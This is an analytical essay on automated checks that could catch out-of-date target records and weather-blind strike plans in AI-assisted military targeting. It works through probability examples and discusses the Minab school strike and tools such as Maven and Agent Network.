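Software can check a whole target list in the time a reviewer needs for a few sites, so a force could use it to choose which cases a person examines first. The faults a check can find depend mainly on what it compares the target or plan with. The table applies seven kinds of check to two faults. One is a site record that still lists a building as a naval facility after it has become a school, as at Minab. The other is a plan to use an infrared-guided missile against a target under cloud, the mismatch that a general described after the Air Force's planning trials.

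| Check | Out-of-date site record | Plan that ignores cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Age and origin of the record | Yes, if the date shows when somebody last observed the site | Catches an old forecast, but not a missing one |
| New images and public maps | Good chance, if the new use is visible or listed | No |
| Rules on weather, law and protected sites | No, if the rules rely on the same record | Yes, if somebody wrote a cloud rule |
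| Uncertainty carried from step to step | Only if the label loses confidence with age | Only if weather is one of the uncertain quantities |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Rarely, because the record looks ordinary | Rarely, because each part of the plan looks ordinary |
| Repeated questions with facts changed | Can show that a tool ignores age, but not that this record is wrong | Yes, if somebody varies the cloud |
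| Second model told to object | Perhaps, if it can search outside the database | Perhaps, from general knowledge |

No armed force seems to have published how often any of these checks catches a wrong target. The judgements in the table therefore rest mostly on how the checks work and on investigators' reports on particular incidents.

### Record age and origin

An age check subtracts the date of an observation from today's date and raises a flag if the result exceeds a limit. The right limit depends on the kind of fact. If buildings change use at a constant rate $h$ per year, the chance that a building's recorded use is wrong after $t$ years is $1 - e^{-ht}$. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a year, the chance is 2% after one year and 18% after ten, while the building's recorded coordinates may still be right after 50. A record therefore needs separate observation dates for a building's location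 and its use.

An age check also has to use the date of the last observation, not the last review. If each of the repeated reviews that Kaine mentions had reset the date, the check would have counted a very old observation of the Minab building as new. That apparently didn't happen, because the alerts that commanders bypassed did mark the old records.

An origin check traces each claim back to the observation behind it. It counts two reports that copied the same archive entry as one source, and it labels conclusions that came from a language model. Such a label might have helped with the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo during the Iran war. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the analyst's AI-formatted report looked like the official documents that decision-makers are used to trusting.

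This format hid the most useful clue to the report's quality. If the report had visibly marked the claim's origin, officers could have gone back to the ship's manifest before aircraft took off. But an origin mark doesn't show that a claim is false, and it is useful only if it stays attached when somebody copies the claim into another document.

### New images and public maps

Change-detection software aligns two pictures of a place, subtracts one from the other and flags differences too large to come from shadows or seasonal change. Albergotti describes it as a tool that reviewers use after they have noticed an anomaly. If it were run on every site beforehand, reviewers would not have to notice an anomaly first.

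The older picture should date from the last time an analyst had good evidence for the label, even if the file contains more recent ones. Builders had finished the school's walls and entrances by about 2017, so comparing images from 2019 and 2026 might have shown almost no change. Comparing the 2026 image with one from 2013 would have shown a new fence, a new entrance and a playground.

In another design, a model estimates the building's present use from just one new image, and the software compares that estimate with the label. This check could have worked at Minab, where open-source satellite imagery showed the building's civilian function by February 2026, as Just Security reports. It would probably miss a school that meets in an ordinary house. If cloud hides the site from an optical satellite, the software should return "no result" and not "no change".

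Public maps and websites provide evidence that doesn't come from satellites. Some targeting experts hope that an automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Minab school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Such sources are useful mainly because the people who write them don't consult the Pentagon's database, so they are unlikely to repeat its mistakes.

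Matching a map entry to a target is difficult here because the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation. If the software searches too small an area, a slight error in the coordinates can make it miss the school, and if it searches too large an area, it flags every barracks with a school nearby. Suppose a city has one school per square kilometre, scattered at random. The chance of finding at least one within a radius of $r$ kilometres is $1 - e^{-\pi r^2}$, or 0.8% for 50 metres, 12% for 200 metres and 54% for 500 metres. A nearby school matters when planners choose a weapon, but it is not evidence that the barracks is mislabelled. Comparing the outlines of buildings would distinguish a mislabelled school from a barracks near a school better than measuring distances from a point.

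Public maps have gaps, and an opponent could list a fictitious school at a missile base. It seems sensible to let a listing trigger a closer look without automatically removing the target, and never to treat a missing listing as confirmation of the target.

This approach is in some tension with the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, under which everyone should share standardised data and "not rely on local databases". Better sharing could have brought the analyst's 2019 remark to the people who needed it. But it would also spread a wrong entry to every user, so at least one check should use a source outside the shared system.

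### Rules that test a plan

The simplest check for the cloud problem is a written rule that rejects a plan if the weapon has an infrared seeker and the forecast shows too much cloud over the target at the time of the attack. The rule needs almost no computing power and gives the same answer every time, and a planner can see why it rejected a plan.

A blank weather field must also stop the plan, or the software will in effect treat unknown weather as clear. Lists of protected sites need the same check, because software that compares targets against an empty list will find none of them protected. In Kunduz, where operators hadn't loaded the list into the aircraft's system, a rule requiring a recent, non-empty list would probably have raised an alarm.

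Automated legal checks can cover only part of the law. Software can confirm that a lawyer has signed the file, or that the estimate of civilian deaths is below the level at which a more senior commander must decide. But nobody has managed to write a list of fields that determines whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Like the lawyers' review, the automated checks also rely on the record's description of the building.

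A no-strike list has the same weakness when it comes from the database that supplied the targets, as the US lists do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites on a target list are stale, and that software checks each one against that database. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a site is stale after it has passed is

$$P(\text{stale} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{stale}) \times 0.02}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{stale}) \times 0.02 + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound}) \times 0.98}$$

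Stale and sound sites are equally likely to pass, because the list matches the database in both cases. After a pass, the chance that a site is stale is therefore still 2%. The check can also do harm, because the file now shows one more completed check and the next reviewer may feel less need to look.

### Uncertainty carried from step to step

A pipeline can pass probabilities to later steps to use in their calculations, instead of turning them into labels partway through. For example, software can generate 1,000 possible versions of the situation, with cloud in as many of them as the forecast suggests, and count the versions in which the plan works.

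In the invented attack on a radar, the infrared missile succeeded 90% of the time in clear sky and 10% in cloud, and the radar-guided missile 80% in both. If the chance of cloud is $q$, the infrared missile succeeds with probability $0.9 - 0.8q$, so it is the better choice only when $q$ is below 12.5%. If the forecast gives a 25% chance of cloud but the planner receives it as "clear", the planner will choose the infrared missile, whose real chance of success is 70%, when the 25% figure would have led it to choose the radar-guided missile.

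This method carries forward only the doubts that somebody has entered. Investigators found high confidence in the Minab site's military classification throughout the targeting chain, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Passing that confidence along would have produced a high number at the end, unless the number also fell as the classification aged. If 2% of such buildings change use each year, an analyst who was 98% sure of a label ten years ago should now be only about 80% sure ($0.98 \times e^{-0.2} \approx 0.80$), which might be low enough for somebody to order a new picture.

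### Calibration and conformal prediction

Carrying probabilities forward makes sense only if they are roughly right. A model is calibrated if the predictions it scores at 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Testers check this by grouping past cases with similar scores. Of 200 detections that scored about 0.8, around 160 should be correct. If only 120 are, developers can adjust the output so that the display shows 0.6 for such cases.

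A calibrated score can still be useless. If 20 of the 1,000 sites were stale, software that gave every site a 2% chance of being stale would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find those 20.

Calibration also weakens under distribution shift. Suppose developers calibrated a detector in a region where half the candidate objects were launchers. A score of 0.8 there means the evidence raised the odds from even to 4 to 1. In a district where only one object in ten is a launcher, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% probability, but the display still shows 0.8. Developers can correct for this if they know the new share of launchers. If snow or camouflage has changed how launchers look, the same score no longer reflects the same strength of evidence, and developers need new labelled examples. The Air Force's overconfident experimental targeting tool shows how far scores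 can drift from actual accuracy.

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a model's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Developers take $n$ cases with known answers that they did not use for training. For each case they calculate $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the score the model gave to the true label, so a large $s$ marks a case in which the model did badly. They sort these values from smallest to largest and, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$, pick the one in position

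$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, it is the 90th value. If that value is 0.80, the software reports every label with a score of at least 0.20.

The hypothetical truck beside the warehouse scored 0.71 as a rocket launcher and 0.24 as a flatbed with cargo. The set would contain both labels, so the reviewer would know the truck might be a flatbed.

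The sets contain the true label in at least 90% of new cases on average, even if the model is poor, provided that the new cases are like the old ones (strictly, that every order of the old and new cases together is equally likely). But the method can still fail completely for one group. If the sets contained the true label for 92% of the 980 sound sites and for none of the 20 stale ones, the overall rate would still be 90.2%. Developers could calibrate separately for stale sites, but only if they had a good number of known examples.

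The guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift. If developers set the 0.20 threshold on summer images, the true label might score below it in 40% of winter images, so the sets would contain the true label only 60% of the time. Some versions of the method give more weight to old cases that resemble the new setting, which requires knowing how the setting has changed. Others adjust the threshold as correct answers arrive. That works for weather forecasts, which forecasters can check the next day, but armed forces may never learn what a destroyed building contained.

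Neither technique applies directly to a label that a person typed into a database ten years ago, because no model scored it. Both could apply to a model that estimates the building's use from a new photograph.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new case lies from the training data. A simple version might compare only brightness. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 15, a snowy image with a brightness of 210 is six standard deviations away, and the software flags it before anyone relies on the model's label. Practical systems measure distance across many learned features.

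Checking whether new inputs resemble the training data should help when a force enters new terrain, and it might have helped Maven's early models in Ukraine. It helps much less against deliberate concealment. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A well-camouflaged launcher looks like a bush, and the training data contain many bushes, so the check is unlikely to flag it.

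A check for unfamiliar inputs can also miss a stale record. An entry for a naval facility, with valid coordinates and a normal category, is among the most familiar inputs a targeting system receives. The infrared missile and the enemy radar are also familiar inputs, and only their combination with cloud is wrong.

### Repeated questions

Testers can ask a model a question several times, changing one thing each time. If only the wording changes, the recommendation should stay the same, and if it doesn't, it deserves little trust. Language models often fail this test, as they did in the experiments on crisis advice.

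A recommendation doesn't deserve much trust just because it is stable across repeated runs. A model that reads "naval facility" in the record can recommend the strike 20 times out of 20. Repetition measures random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't test the label, which is the same in every run.

Testers learn more by changing the facts the planner is given. They can run it once with clear sky and once with full cloud. If it picks the infrared missile both times, it isn't using the weather, and testers can tell this without knowing the best plan. They can also change the date of a site's last observation from 2025 to 2013 and see whether the site's rank falls. If it doesn't, the ranking ignores age, although this test doesn't show which records are actually stale.

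The testers still have to think of the fact to change. They could vary every fact, but the number of runs grows quickly. A plan with 30 facts needs 30 extra runs to change each fact once and another 435 to change each pair, so 1,000 plans would need 465,000 extra runs. Computing capacity for classified work is limited. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, calling computing power one of the department's biggest challenges because so much of it has to be secure.

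### A second model told to object

Some designers use a second model to look for reasons against the first model's output. An inspector general wanted a human to play a similar role in strike cells. Unlike a rule, a language model can identify a problem that nobody listed. Its training data probably included the fact that cloud blocks infrared sensors, so it might flag the weather even if the planning software has no field for it.

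Whether the second model can catch the error in the stale record depends on the data available to it. With only the file, it can flag that the entry is old but can't detect that children now use the building. If it can search public maps or order a new image, it has a fair chance of finding the school. Access to a new source probably matters more here than the instruction to be critical.

*TeamBench* and similar experiments provide discouraging evidence about AI reviewers. The verifiers in *TeamBench* weren't ordered to argue against the work. Such orders might help, but a model that must object will nearly always find something to object to. If it objects to 99% of bad plans and 95% of good ones, an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 2% to only about 2.1%.

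Developers could require each objection to name a checkable fact, such as "a public map lists a school at these coordinates", which takes a minute to confirm. A general objection like "the intelligence may be out of date" is true of almost any file. Developers should also run the second model on plans known to be sound, to measure how often it raises convincing false alarms.

### Tools added after the Minab strike

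The New Indian Express reports that since the strike, Palantir has developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could disqualify it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets, and staff receive more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near them.

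Both articles summarise Bloomberg's reporting, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Bloomberg's first account of the re-review tool relied on one unnamed source. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the strike inaccurate, according to *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone.

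If the description is right, the added open-source intelligence is the change most likely to have exposed the Minab error, because it comes from outside the targeting database. A tool that only reread the database would have found a consistent entry for a naval facility. There seem to be no public figures for how many flags the new functions raise or how many are correct. Palantir may have a commercial reason to produce such figures, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection.

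The Yeshiva World adds that Maven can't correct the authoritative database. A flag may keep a school off today's list, but the entry stays wrong until someone with access changes it. Until then, another command that builds a list from the database could select the school again.

The Pentagon's own effort, Agent Network, is harder to classify. Introduced on 25 June 2026, it is a set of connected AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision). The Los Angeles Times presents it as similar to the proposed map check, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also treats it as a step in that direction. But the official description, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, stresses speed, with tools meant to shorten the time from intelligence to options for commanders.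 MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses.

Agent Network might still help with stale records. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. They could find an analyst's note in one system that contradicts a label in another, if someone connected the right systems and assigned them that task. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and a lower risk of collateral damage, but Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* continuing concern about how it will govern such agents. The named partners are the Pacific, Southern and European commands, not Central Command, which carried out the Minab strike.

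If the agents mainly produce more options from the same records, they will increase the number of mistakes. If 2% of the sites on a list are stale, a list twice as long with the same error rate will contain twice as many stale sites.

### The cost of false alarms

Checks that catch stale records also flag some sound ones. In the invented list of 1,000 sites, 20 records are stale. A check that catches 80% of the stale records and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise $0.80 \times 20 = 16$ correct flags and $0.10 \times 980 = 98$ false ones. Only 14% of the 114 flags would be correct, and the check would miss four stale records.

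Stale records are still about seven times more common in the flagged group than in the full list. A random selection of 114 sites would include, on average, two or three of the 20 stale ones. At 20 minutes per site, checking the 114 flagged sites takes 38 hours, against 333 hours for all 1,000. Five people could check the flagged sites in a day, while one person, the reported size of Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts, would need almost a working week.

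Harper quotes a Pentagon official as saying that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran campaign. At the same invented rates, checking every target would raise about 1,480 flags, or 39 a day, and would miss 52 stale sites. The true share of stale records could well have been higher than assumed here, given the age of the intelligence behind the opening targets.

Reviewers who see six false alarms for every correct one may begin to dismiss flags without looking. If they dismiss half of the correct flags, the check that caught 80% in a test prevents only 40% of the mistakes in use. A stricter threshold reduces this danger but lets more stale sites through:

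| Setting | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Stale sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 313 | 6% | 1 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 32 | 38% | 8 |

Adding a second check that uses a different source works better than any of these thresholds alone. Suppose a map comparison catches 70% of stale sites and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the original check's. About 16 sites receive both flags, and 70% of them are stale, so reviewers should start there. Another 145 receive one flag. Reviewing both groups would cover about 19 of the 20 stale sites. If the second check used the same archive as the first, most of this gain would disappear.

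A commander without time to examine the 114 flagged sites could leave them all off the first day's list. This would prevent 16 of the 20 mistaken strikes and postpone 98 legitimate ones, a tenth of the legitimate targets. The delay may matter little for fixed buildings, although an opponent warned by the first wave could move equipment out of them overnight.
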